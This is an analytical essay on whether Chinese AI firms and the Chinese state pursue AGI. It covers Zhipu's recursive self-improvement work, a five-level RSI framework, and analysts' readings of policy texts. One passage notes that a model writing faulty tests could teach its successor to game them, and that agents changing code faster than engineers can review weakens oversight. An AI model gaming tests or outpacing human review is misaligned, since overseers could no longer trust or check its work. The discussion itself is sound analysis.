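Tang Jie of Zhipu has changed his emphasis the most. His earlier statements paired larger models with embodiment and the study of the brain. 吕 (2026) reported in *下半年新模型竞赛启动前，智谱授权配售新H股募资* that by July 2026 Tang was talking about new model architectures that could handle very long inputs, compress knowledge better, and remember and keep learning. On August 31 he told investors that the next major model, GLM-6.0, would be "fully self-training". In Singapore in early October he named RSI and agents that work for longer with less supervision as two routes for the next generation. By November he was calling RSI a critical pathway to AGI, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

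Tang could hold both his old view and his new one without contradicting himself. A robot learns by acting and seeing what happens, and so does an agent that changes a program and runs it. The agent's "world" is a computer cluster, which gives faster feedback than the physical world, with less risk of damage.

Tang Jie's best evidence is a job that Zhipu, the company he founded, gave its own model. Zhipu wanted to run GLM-5.3-Flash for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. According to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026), an agent powered by GLM-5.3 did most of the work. In two weeks the system's throughput, the amount it could process in a given time, rose to 3.2 times the baseline. Tang announced the result on September 17. "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists," he wrote, as quoted in 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环*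 (2026). He meant a loop in which a model improves the system and the system serves the model.

Tang also said that agents can usually write the code but often can't identify why performance has worsened. If a test shows only that throughput fell by 20 percent, the agent can't determine which part of the system is at fault or what to measure next, and each full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built what Tang calls dense feedback, a set of quick checks on small parts of the system. The checks show whether a calculation is correct, which steps take the most time, and which option is faster under which conditions.

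In one case, the agent followed a chain of calls between two programming languages and found an unreleased lock that kept data transfers from running alongside other work. Fixing this cut the transfer overhead from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent. In another case, the agent rewrote a piece of code that was doing the same calculation four times, and the new version ran 1.71 times as fast.

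This is real engineering of the kind that companies pay people well to do. But the agent made a model cheaper to run, which is different from making it more intelligent. The starting point may also have been slow, since Tang describes immature software with missing components and documentation that often left engineers guessing. (雷峰网 reports that the cost of running the model ended up level with that on mainstream Nvidia chips, so the final result was good by any standard.)

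A simple calculation shows how far a gain like this can go. Suppose that running models takes up a share $p$ of the time needed to develop the next model, and that an agent makes this part $S$ times as fast. Development then takes this fraction of the time it took before:

$$1 - p + \frac{p}{S}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $S$ is 3.2, the fraction is about 0.66. Even if running models took no time, the fraction would be 0.5. For the gains to keep compounding, the loop has to include the rest of the work, such as deciding what to train and judging whether the training succeeded.

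Zhipu plans to extend it. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* quotes the company's definition of "Fully Self Training", in which the next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built. The plan has three parts. Models will generate and select training data by playing against each other and checking the results, with some human spot checks. Agents will turn real-world tasks into training environments, attempt the tasks themselves and write the programs that judge the answers. Models will also keep improving the software that trains and runs them, as in the September job.

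The second part is risky because if a model writes a faulty test, its successor may learn to pass it before writing tests of its own. Tang seems to recognize a similar problem. 雷峰网 quotes him as saying that the hardest problem, harder than enlarging the model, is getting it to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to evaluate the results of its own training. Those judgments are a large part of what a researcher does, so he is admitting that the loop still lacks one of its most important pieces.

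Tang says that people still set the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change. Li reports that Tang also warns of new risks for human oversight. The two points are related because, if an agent can make changes faster than engineers can review them, the company must either slow the agent down or review its changes less carefully.

### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

A week before Tang's post, 35 Chinese researchers published a report with the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They work at universities including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua, at the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and at companies including ByteDance and SenseTime. The model company ModelBest (面壁) was also heavily involved. The report looks at RSI partly as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*

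The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the report's five levels, which depend on how much of the improvement process the AI controls:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed. It needs to be able to write code and run experiments, but people decide what to change.
2. AI finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. It therefore has to diagnose a failure as well as carry out a repair.
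3. AI decides what the model should learn next. This requires some judgment about which experience would be useful.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after release. It would have to keep learning in use.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself. It would need to invent a better way of improving models and recognize that it was better.

虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) names two unsolved problems at the higher levels: catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a model learned earlier, and the difficulty of automating research judgment. The first mainly affects models that keep learning. The second is close to Tang's worry about models that evaluate their own training.

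The 35 researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and only 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. These figures describe what each paper's system is meant to control, and a paper can reach Level 5 with a small prototype. The Rundown AI notes that nobody has yet shown the sustained gains over successive generations of models that "recursive" is supposed to mean.

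Chinese accounts rank today's leading systems differently. 雷峰网 says most are between Levels 1 and 2, with early examples of Levels 3 and 4 in fields such as software engineering, and Level 5 only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes. 虎嗅网 puts most of them at Levels 2 to 3. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because the same system can choose its own repairs in one part of the work and follow instructions in another.

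The levels are also a poor measure of how useful a system is. ModelBest had AI write a program for training large models from scratch. 雷峰网 reports that the program matched the baseline performance of Megatron-LM, an established Nvidia program, in eight hours and overtook it in two and a half days. The site estimates that three to five top engineers would have needed at least six months. But people chose this task, and ModelBest's AI doesn't yet decide what to train or why. A clumsy system that redesigned its own learning method would have a better claim to Level 5, even if its performance got worse.

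For the same reason, Level 5 doesn't have to mean that people have lost control. In the report's scheme, they can still set objectives, protect the tests from interference, decide how much computing power the system gets, and veto a release. OpenAI uses a different kind of measure, and one of its warning signs is sustained progress between model generations in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. A company could cross that line at Level 2 if its AI did human-directed work fast enough.

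### A loop through the physical world

In a 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese and American developers have different theories of how AI will improve itself. American companies expect this to happen through code, with AI systems that do research building better ones. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and founders want it to happen through interaction with the physical world, as in the closed loop that Zhang Peng of Z.ai described. That loop would take much longer to close, because objects take time to move and robots are expensive.

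Qian thinks a shortage of chips helps to explain the preference. If progress depends on automating research with enormous amounts of computing power, China is at a disadvantage. If it depends on robots and data from factories, China's manufacturing becomes an advantage. A motive like this doesn't make the theory wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the fact that many Chinese experts believe it. (Qian makes the same point about Americans, who have plenty of chips and a theory in which chips are decisive.)

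Part of this analysis is now out of date. Qian was struck by how rarely Chinese researchers treated coding as the key to everything, but *The Last AI Built by Humans* later called coding the clearest route to recursive self-improvement, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Zhipu used that phrase, in English, in an announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Researchers still discuss embodiment, but at Zhipu, at least, the existing self-improvement loop relies on coding.

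Qian's argument that a company can work on self-improvement without using the term has held up better. In February 2026 MiniMax, which many of its Chinese peers regarded as purely commercial, said AI was already writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of agents' work back into training, and said it had discovered more than 100 new network architectures in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement (RSI). Qian concludes that whether such terms appear in speeches is a poor guide to what laboratories are doing.

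### Doubts inside the industry

Some Chinese AI researchers think claims about recursive self-improvement (RSI) go beyond what the technology can do. Qu Ao (瞿骜), a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, argues this in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026). Agents can now read code, change it, run it and repeat the process for long periods. Qu considers this the most important change of 2026 because it turned self-improvement from a concept into an engineering problem. But only partial loops work so far, and the article calls RSI "still a gimmick".

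Others question the priority given to AGI. Zhang Yaqin has said that most Chinese companies work on applications. He is interested in AGI himself, so he has no obvious reason to play down companies' interest in it. ChinaTalk quotes a similar view from Gong Ke, the head of an AI strategy institute, who thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing a grand narrative about AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei says China focuses on practical development problems. Many Chinese researchers who study AI governance believe DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, are the only companies in the country really pursuing AGI.

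These remarks are about what companies choose to work on, not whether large models could lead to AGI. Judging by MiniMax's 80 percent figure, a company focused on products may end up automating its own research anyway. Still, the remarks are a reason not to treat Liang, Wu and Tang as spokesmen for the whole industry.

### How much a founder's statement proves

A speech about AGI is evidence that a founder expects it only to the extent that a founder who doesn't would be less likely to give the speech. If 90 percent of founders who expect AGI would talk about it in public, and 60 percent of those who don't would do so too because the subject attracts money and staff, a listener who started at even odds that a founder was sincere should move only to 60 percent after hearing the speech. These numbers are invented, but the real share of founders who would talk about AGI without expecting it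 can't be very low. 雷峰网 reports that putting "Self-Training" in a pitch to Chinese investors adds at least 20 percent to a company's valuation. Zhipu's shares rose 8.29 percent on the day of Tang's post.

Liang's statement seems stronger than most because DeepSeek's published work has followed the paths he named. Tang's post also has some weight, because he said the company was "far from" RSI, which someone only promoting the company might have left out, and because he gave technical details that other engineers can examine. One of the agent's fixes went into a public software project, where anyone can read it.

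Statements to a stock exchange should be more reliable than speeches, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has raised more money from investors twice since. In July it raised about HK$31.4 billion, and 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026) lists "general AI" (通用人工智能) research among the uses. 吕's account of the details suggests that "general AI" here mostly means large models. The research money would pay for staff, technical services and computing power for Zhipu's own large models, and would repay loans for computing power.

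In September, Zhipu raised about HK$39.3 billion (US$5 billion), which Chinese headlines described as a bet on recursive self-improvement (RSI). 陈 (2026), in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI*, reports that the company will "explore" having each model train in environments built by the previous one. About 60 percent of the money is set aside for a category that includes the next GLM model and Fully Self Training, but also large-scale training, computing power and "production inference", which means running models for paying customers. Zhipu could therefore spend the full 60 percent as promised and put very little of it into self-improvement.

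The investors weren't necessarily betting on AGI either. Part of the September money came from zero-interest bonds that holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50 each. 龙 reports in *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元，主要用于算力基础设施与模型研发* that this was about 13 percent above the last closing price, so buyers need the share price to rise, which could happen without AGI. Investors also bought new shares from Zhipu, but at HK$714, less than half the July price of HK$1,588.

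Zhipu's accounts are good evidence that it is serious about building better models. In the first half of 2026 it spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan, and lost 2.07 billion yuan, according to Tencent News's *智谱的钱花哪儿了？* (2026). A company that only wanted to sell existing models could have spent much less. The spending is weaker evidence that Zhipu expects AGI, because a company that expected only a large market for coding agents might spend just as heavily.

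Zhipu's financial report does mention AGI, in a formula that sets its commercial value equal to the upper limit of intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens used. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for use. The formula is a reasonable way to think about revenue, but "AGI" is a strange term to use in it, because nothing in it requires human-level ability and it would apply equally well to a chatbot.

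The Rundown AI suggests that anyone who claims RSI should report how much research the system did, how much time and money it took, and what people contributed. Tang's September post partly does this by giving a defined job, a two-week deadline and a measured gain. Yicai's summary says only that the agent did "most of the work", without specifying what people did. If people did the rest by deciding what to try next, they were still doing the research.

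## Two outside readings of China's aims

Foreign governments care more about whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI than whether Zhipu expects it, because the state can direct far more money and people than one company can. Some outside analysts think China is seriously pursuing general AI. Others think the state isn't racing to AGI and wants AI for economic growth and political control. The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest, partly because they are often describing different people in China.

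### The argument that China is pursuing general AI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued for years that China means what it says about general AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, give the fullest recent version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Government bodies and many of China's top AI scientists say that they are working toward AGI.
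2. Chinese researchers publish work that fits those statements.
3. National and local governments back institutes and innovation centers for this research.
4. China follows several routes to AGI at once, so it doesn't depend on large models alone.
5. Practical uses of AI don't compete with AGI, because AI that works in the real world gathers the experience that AGI will need.
6. So China is on a path toward both goals, and other countries should take its claims about AGI seriously.

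Much of the dispute with other analysts is over whether practical uses of AI compete with work toward AGI. Hannas and colleagues argue that a government that pays for factory robots is also paying for AGI research. They give the example of a car assembly line, where today's robots stay in one place and repeat one job. Embodied robots could move along the line, build a sports car, then an SUV and then a light truck, and adapt when something changed. They would collect data on how they handled parts and dealt with people, share it with one another and improve. Hannas and colleagues expect such systems to hallucinate less than chatbots, since the physical world constrains them, and to shorten the path to AGI by pooling what they learn.

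That is a good answer to people who point out that Beijing's plans are mostly about areas such as factories and hospitals. But a state that wanted AGI and a state that only wanted better factories would both buy the robots, so buying them is weak evidence for either aim. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will "simply lead to greater functionality for robots".

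The argument therefore depends heavily on what Chinese officials and scientists say. Hannas and colleagues list 17 policy announcements and events between May 2023 and October 2025, but mention AGI in describing only five of them. Those five don't include the two most authoritative entries, the premier's 2025 work report and the Party's October 2025 plenum. The scientists are more direct. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science and technology, says China must "explore the development of AGI in multiple ways".

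CSET also uses the variety of routes as its main reply to critics. Several op-ed writers had argued that America's fixation on large language models was distracting its companies from practical applications. CSET agreed with them, and also that China was spreading AI through society faster. But it said China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was investing in large models, brain-inspired AI, embodied AI and hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces. An analyst who looks only for a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI could miss most of this work.

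Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a bolder claim about the Party leadership. In Johnson's account, the 2017 national plan made AI that generalizes a long-term research aim, and Xi Jinping urged scientists the next year to explore uncharted areas of AI. Cities and provinces then tested policies labeled as general AI. Because of DeepSeek's R1 model, leaders came to believe in early 2025 that AGI was within reach, and by August national plans had tied advanced models to targets with deadlines. Johnson calls frontier research and wide deployment "two inseparable pillars", with research giving the Party control of the technology and deployment giving it growth and legitimacy.

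Some people look for a Chinese Manhattan Project and don't find one. Johnson argues that an AGI program under what the Party calls the "new national system" would have no single laboratory or budget for outsiders to find. Under this system, the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

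Johnson often reads AGI into texts that don't mention it, which weakens the case. Johnson says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and calls a later speech a "tacit endorsement". If Xi's silence about AGI counts as support for it, it is hard to see what he could have said that would count against Johnson's reading. Johnson also treats Eddie Wu's speech about superintelligence as a sign of what the Party-state believes, though Wu was speaking for Alibaba.

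### The argument that the state wants growth and control

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, put the opposite case in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has argued much the same in testimony and articles. MERICS, a Berlin institute for the study of China, pays more attention to control. Combined, their argument runs:

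1. China's top leaders haven't made AGI a national priority or target.
2. Most of their influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.
3. The leaders treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which pays off when it spreads through the economy.
4. They also want AI that they can control and that helps them govern.
5. A state racing to AGI would set up something like the Manhattan Project, pool its computing power and guard its best models, and China has done none of these.
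6. So the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI. It wants AI as a tool of growth and control.

Chan compares the AI+ initiative with "Internet+", a 2015 plan to spread the internet through industry and public services. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that what mattered was who could make the most of it over the long run. Chan also finds little sign in China of the American worry that the first country to reach AGI will have an advantage nobody can overcome. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown it works.

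But *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford* (Zhou, 2026) reports one academic's warning that falling behind could even shift the balance of leverage over Taiwan. One academic doesn't speak for the state. The bigger problem for Chan's argument is that even a government that badly wanted AGI would have reason not to race if it shared Yao's confidence, because it could copy whatever worked and let American companies pay for the failed experiments.

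The advisers' doubts are also ambiguous. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most influential advisers consider existing methods a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Hannas and colleagues report nearly the same opinion among Chinese scientists and conclude that China is trying other routes. Both inferences are reasonable, because people who doubt large language models can expect AGI to come later and still want it.

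Chan (2026) told Congress in April that China does have a "Manhattan Project-like program", but that its purpose is to build a largely self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain. So Beijing knows how to organize a crash program and has chosen to do so for chips rather than AGI. But advanced chips are what Chinese AI developers lack most, and a government that wanted AGI in fifteen years might well start there. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Believer points to a $47 billion state chip fund. The Skeptic replies that ordinary economic or military concerns could equally justify the spending. That seems right, so the chip program does little to support either side.

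Chan also says that Chinese companies are running different races from American ones, including one for efficiency. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each token. They also store numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory a model needs, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. But Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories do this "largely out of necessity". A laboratory that can't get enough chips will work on efficiency whatever it hopes to build, so its efficient models are poor evidence about its goals.

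The MERICS version differs from Chan's in that the Party sees AI as much more than a better internet. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati writes that the Party sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology". Its leaders hope AI will help them predict crime and protests, cope with an aging population and tackle climate change. Arcesati calls this mindset "techno-solutionist" and doubts that it will pay off, but leaders who expect so much from AI can hardly be indifferent to how capable it becomes. Arcesati also says that Beijing frames AI as both a global public good and "the ultimate weapon in international competition".

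Control can also mean several things. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) says officials want widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. None of these goals rules out AGI, and Johnson expects the Party to want AGI under the same kind of control.

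Some supporters of this reading build it into their definitions. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, defines "General AI" as China's term for AI with broad abilities and says that, unlike AGI, it focuses on goals such as manufacturing productivity. That definition describes some Chinese documents well, but it means that no Chinese text about 通用人工智能, even one by Zhu Songchun, could count as evidence of interest in human-level AI.

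### One meeting, several interpretations

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and analysts have drawn very different conclusions from it. Johnson describes Xi's remarks there as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Speaking months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Xi asked for advances in basic theory and told his colleagues to seize the initiative. Chan notes that Xi called AI a strategic technology without mentioning AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* highlights the instruction in state television's headline to "maintain an application-oriented approach".

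In a 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, Zilan Qian reports that the expert who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, a detail the others leave out. Zheng uses "AGI" to mean machines that not only process data but also sense their physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust. China's leaders have therefore taken advice from someone with a definite idea of AGI, which makes it harder to believe that they have never thought about it, but doesn't show that they adopted it as a goal. They chose to broadcast a message about applications, and Chan's reading of this meeting is the stronger one.

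### Where both can be right

Chan allows many exceptions. The testimony names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the earlier newsletter adds the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Chan also lists state-run laboratories that openly pursue AGI, including BIGAI, a similar institute in Chongqing and a new center at the University of Science and Technology of China. So Chan accepts that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research and denies only that national policymakers are focused on it.

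The other authors also qualify their claims. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China is not "presently" racing. MERICS lists growth, economic and military power, and "(possibly)" AGI as the benefits Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI. Hannas and colleagues agree that China wants practical applications, but complain that talk of an "AGI race" usually equates winning with spending heavily on large models.

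Much of both readings can be true at once. The American government has funded research on fusion power for decades without making fusion the center of its energy policy. Similarly, Chinese scientists and companies could be seeking AGI, with some public money, while the state concentrates on spreading the AI that already exists. ChinaTalk's staged debate sided with the Skeptic on government policy but also criticized the question "Is China racing to AGI?" for treating China as a single actor.

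Qian suggests how such an arrangement could work. State-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ initiative creatively to justify AGI research, and academics write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing or public data. If that is common, institutes and papers about AGI could multiply without any top leader deciding to pursue AGI. Some AGI research would also be disguised as work on applications.

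Racing to build AGI requires expecting it soon as well as wanting it. ChinaTalk's definition of "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming, includes the belief that it will probably arrive within years rather than decades. A government without that belief could still fund AGI research patiently. Hannas and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on Beijing expecting AGI soon, so most of it would still hold if Chan is right about the race. But Johnson and Chan can't both be right, because they disagree about whether the leadership has made AGI a goal at all.

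### What changed in 2026

None of the main authors seems to have publicly changed position in 2026, but opinion around them has shifted. Qian writes that many China watchers used to be reassured by the idea that Beijing saw AI mainly as a driver of economic growth. Qian thinks this became harder to believe in March, when the new Five-Year Plan listed general AI separately from general-purpose large models. Qian still concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which is a smaller change than the argument seems to lead to.

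After Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Zhipu released GLM 5.2, The Wire China published a rebuttal of the view in its 2025 essay. The rebuttal called it a "misconception" to treat Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China is not AGI-pilled. But strong models from private companies don't refute a claim about the state's priorities, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had already written in 2025 that some Chinese models matched the Western frontier.

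Chan still held the same view in June, describing China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, agreed that China is pursuing applications but thought the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America. Chan's account of the companies does vary. In February, Chan wrote that many top company leaders talk openly about pursuing AGI, "and quite frequently", but in June said that some founders talk about it "to some extent".

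Chan said a government push for closed models would be one sign of a race to AGI. It is now less clear whether Beijing is making that push. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of July 7 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Yet leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and Xi praised open source again at the July conference. Even if regulators impose the limits, Beijing may want only to stop know-how from leaking abroad, a motive that Arcesati also considers.

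Arcesati says Xi's July speech included his first known reference to a "loss of control" specific to AI. A leader who worries about this presumably thinks AI could become very capable, but Arcesati cautions that the speech doesn't clearly show concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, leaders might also take AGI more seriously as the models improve.

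*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a position between the camps. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. That conclusion would be hard to disprove. Stokes's more useful claim is that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

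### What the analysts stand to gain

Hannas was the CIA's senior expert on China open-source analysis before joining CSET. He and his colleagues recommend "a broad monitoring effort" to follow Chinese AI, and CSET describes its study of cognitive AI in China as a "one-shot" model "in search of sustained institutional sponsorship". These analysts are asking for money to continue this kind of work, and the request is more persuasive if China is serious about AGI. That is a reason to check their evidence, which they themselves encourage. They say that existing research gives only a "fractional view" of Chinese AI and that analysts should benchmark China's claims to avoid "blind alleys".

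If Johnson is biased, the bias seems to come from the method, because someone who reads eight years of Party documents looking for "a clear throughline" will probably find one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh studies the risks of advanced AI, and the essay written with Loke calls for the United States to cooperate with China on safety, which is easier to recommend if China isn't racing to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out in turn that American AI companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They are right that companies such as OpenAI have an incentive to say China is racing, but the claim could still be true.

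Chan asks Congress to put more effort into energy, open models and computing power for researchers, and not to treat export controls as a substitute. Those priorities make the most sense if the two countries are competing in several ways at once. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026) was written for a project that the German research ministry funds to inform government and business. (This is Wendy Chang, not CSET's Huey-Meei Chang.) Germany makes a lot of cars and machinery, so its officials have good reason to ask about factory robots before AGI.

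### Four questions that divide them

Better evidence on four questions would help to decide between the readings:

1. What do official texts commit the state to? Johnson finds AGI in national plans as an explicit goal, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the leaders have yet to make it a target.
2. What do published papers prove? Hannas and colleagues list an earlier CSET assessment of the scientific literature that "validates China's public claim" to be working toward AGI. But scientists can work toward AGI without the leadership sharing their goal.
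3. What do money and institutions show? CSET treats new research centers as a sign of national commitment. Chan looks for a crash program and finds one only for chips.
4. What can the systems do? Test scores can't reveal a government's intentions, but they can show how close Chinese developers are to the American frontier, and whether Yao is right that China can quickly catch up.

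## What government documents commit China to

Chinese national policy texts have mentioned general AI since 2017, but only briefly. The dates and numerical targets they set are for spreading AI through the economy. The disagreement over whether the leadership has made AGI a goal therefore depends largely on how one reads a few short phrases.

The weight of a phrase depends on who issued it. The Politburo outranks every government body, but the public sees only short summaries of its meetings. The National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts the five-year plans, which guide every ministry and province. The State Council issues other national plans. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) pays for basic research. A city can commit only its own money and staff.

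| Text | Issuing body | Wording | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories" | A place on a list of research topics |
| Meeting summary, April 2023 | Politburo | 要重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of general AI" | No target, money or agency |
| General AI measures, May 2023 | Beijing city government | 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI" | City support for research, but no date for general AI |
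| Research guidelines, January 2025 | NSFC | 可通用, "generalizable", in the program's title | Grants |
| Innovation tasks, April 2025 | Shanghai's economy and information technology commission | 新一代通用人工智能, "new-generation general AI" | A list of tasks for teams to take on |
| AI+ initiative, August 2025 | State Council | No direct reference | Targets for AI use in 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI" | No target, money or agency |

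### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) appears once in the State Council's 2017 plan, in a box of basic research topics. The box has eight headings. General AI is the last of five topics under the first heading, big data intelligence, and is followed by "etc."

Even this phrase may not refer to general AI. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so it could mean "mathematical models of general AI" or "general mathematical models of AI". Elsewhere, the plan uses 通用, the word for "general", to describe multipurpose computing architectures, software and technical standards, which slightly favors the second reading. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which also changes "mathematical" to "data". An English reader looking for AGI would probably miss that line.

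CSET's study of cognitive AI says the 2017 plan "announced" China's intent to create AGI. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, instead calls the 2026 plan the "first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. Johnson supports both claims. He quotes the 2017 phrase as proof that general AI was already a research target, but says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

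The 2017 and 2026 plans contain the same six characters, so on the most natural reading Trivium is wrong about the first mention. It could defend the claim by reading the 2017 phrase as "general mathematical models of AI". Something did change in 2026, as Trivium says, when general AI moved from a list of research topics to the main text of a five-year plan.

CSET is right that the State Council's 2017 plan uses the term general AI, but the plan treats it as a research topic and doesn't announce an intention to build it. A separate part of the plan sets out goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goals include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving problems together), but not in general AI.

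Other passages support CSET's case more strongly. The State Council wanted AI with "strong generalization" (强泛化能力) and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. It also wanted researchers to achieve "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. This last goal could describe AGI, but a doctor working with a very good diagnostic program might also meet it, since the plan's research topics under this heading include keeping a "human in the loop" and cooperation between brains and machines.

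These passages amount to a plan for general AI under CSET's 2022 definition, since the State Council announced an intention to build advanced AI. They do not meet the 2025 definition because it requires a goal of matching most human cognitive skills, which the State Council did not set.

### First-mover advantage in what?

CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* also says that the Chinese scholars who take AGI seriously are working under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage" over other countries. A reader could easily take this to mean that Beijing has ordered its scientists to reach AGI first.

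The phrase 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage") occurs twice in the 2017 plan. Both times it refers to AI as a whole, and neither passage is near the one about general AI. In the opening paragraph, the State Council calls for building China's first-mover advantage "in the development of AI". Later it calls for strengthening original innovation in AI to build that advantage faster.

*China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) had stayed closer to the text, describing a first-mover advantage in artificial intelligence that the state would pursue partly by modeling human cognition. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, published soon after the plan, linked the phrase to becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Even "primary" may be too strong, because the Chinese word, 主要, can also mean "major", which would not require China to be first.

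The plan's funding and targets were also for AI in general. The State Council promised more public funding without giving a figure and expected the market to lead. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It also planned a major national AI project surrounded by many smaller ones. The project would fund work on several theories, including big data intelligence, so some of the money could have reached work on general AI, although the project's description doesn't mention general AI.

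### What the Politburo's sentence set off

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to "attach importance to" (重视) the development of artificial general intelligence, create an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. The instruction appeared in the summary of a meeting about the economy. "Attach importance to" expresses an attitude without giving anyone a task.

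Yet local governments acted quickly on the Party leadership's reference to AGI. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Tao, Han and colleagues from the consultancy Sinolytics, says that Guangdong and Anhui issued guidelines for building AGI as a result. Beijing issued its measures within about a month. Even a dozen characters from the top of the Party can evidently lead several governments to act.

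Their responses were mostly less ambitious than AGI. Anhui co-hosted a national contest for applications of general AI, where a good entry might have been a hospital chatbot. The contest attracted more than 300 project teams, and Johnson reports that winners who located their projects in the province could receive large subsidies. A similar contest in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies.

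Beijing's measures went further, with items 7 to 11 covering how to build general AI technology. Most of that part is about large models: research on algorithms, platforms for testing the models, and operating systems and compilers to run them. Item 11 covers new paths to general AI, among which Hannas and colleagues list "general agents", embodied AI and brain-inspired AI.

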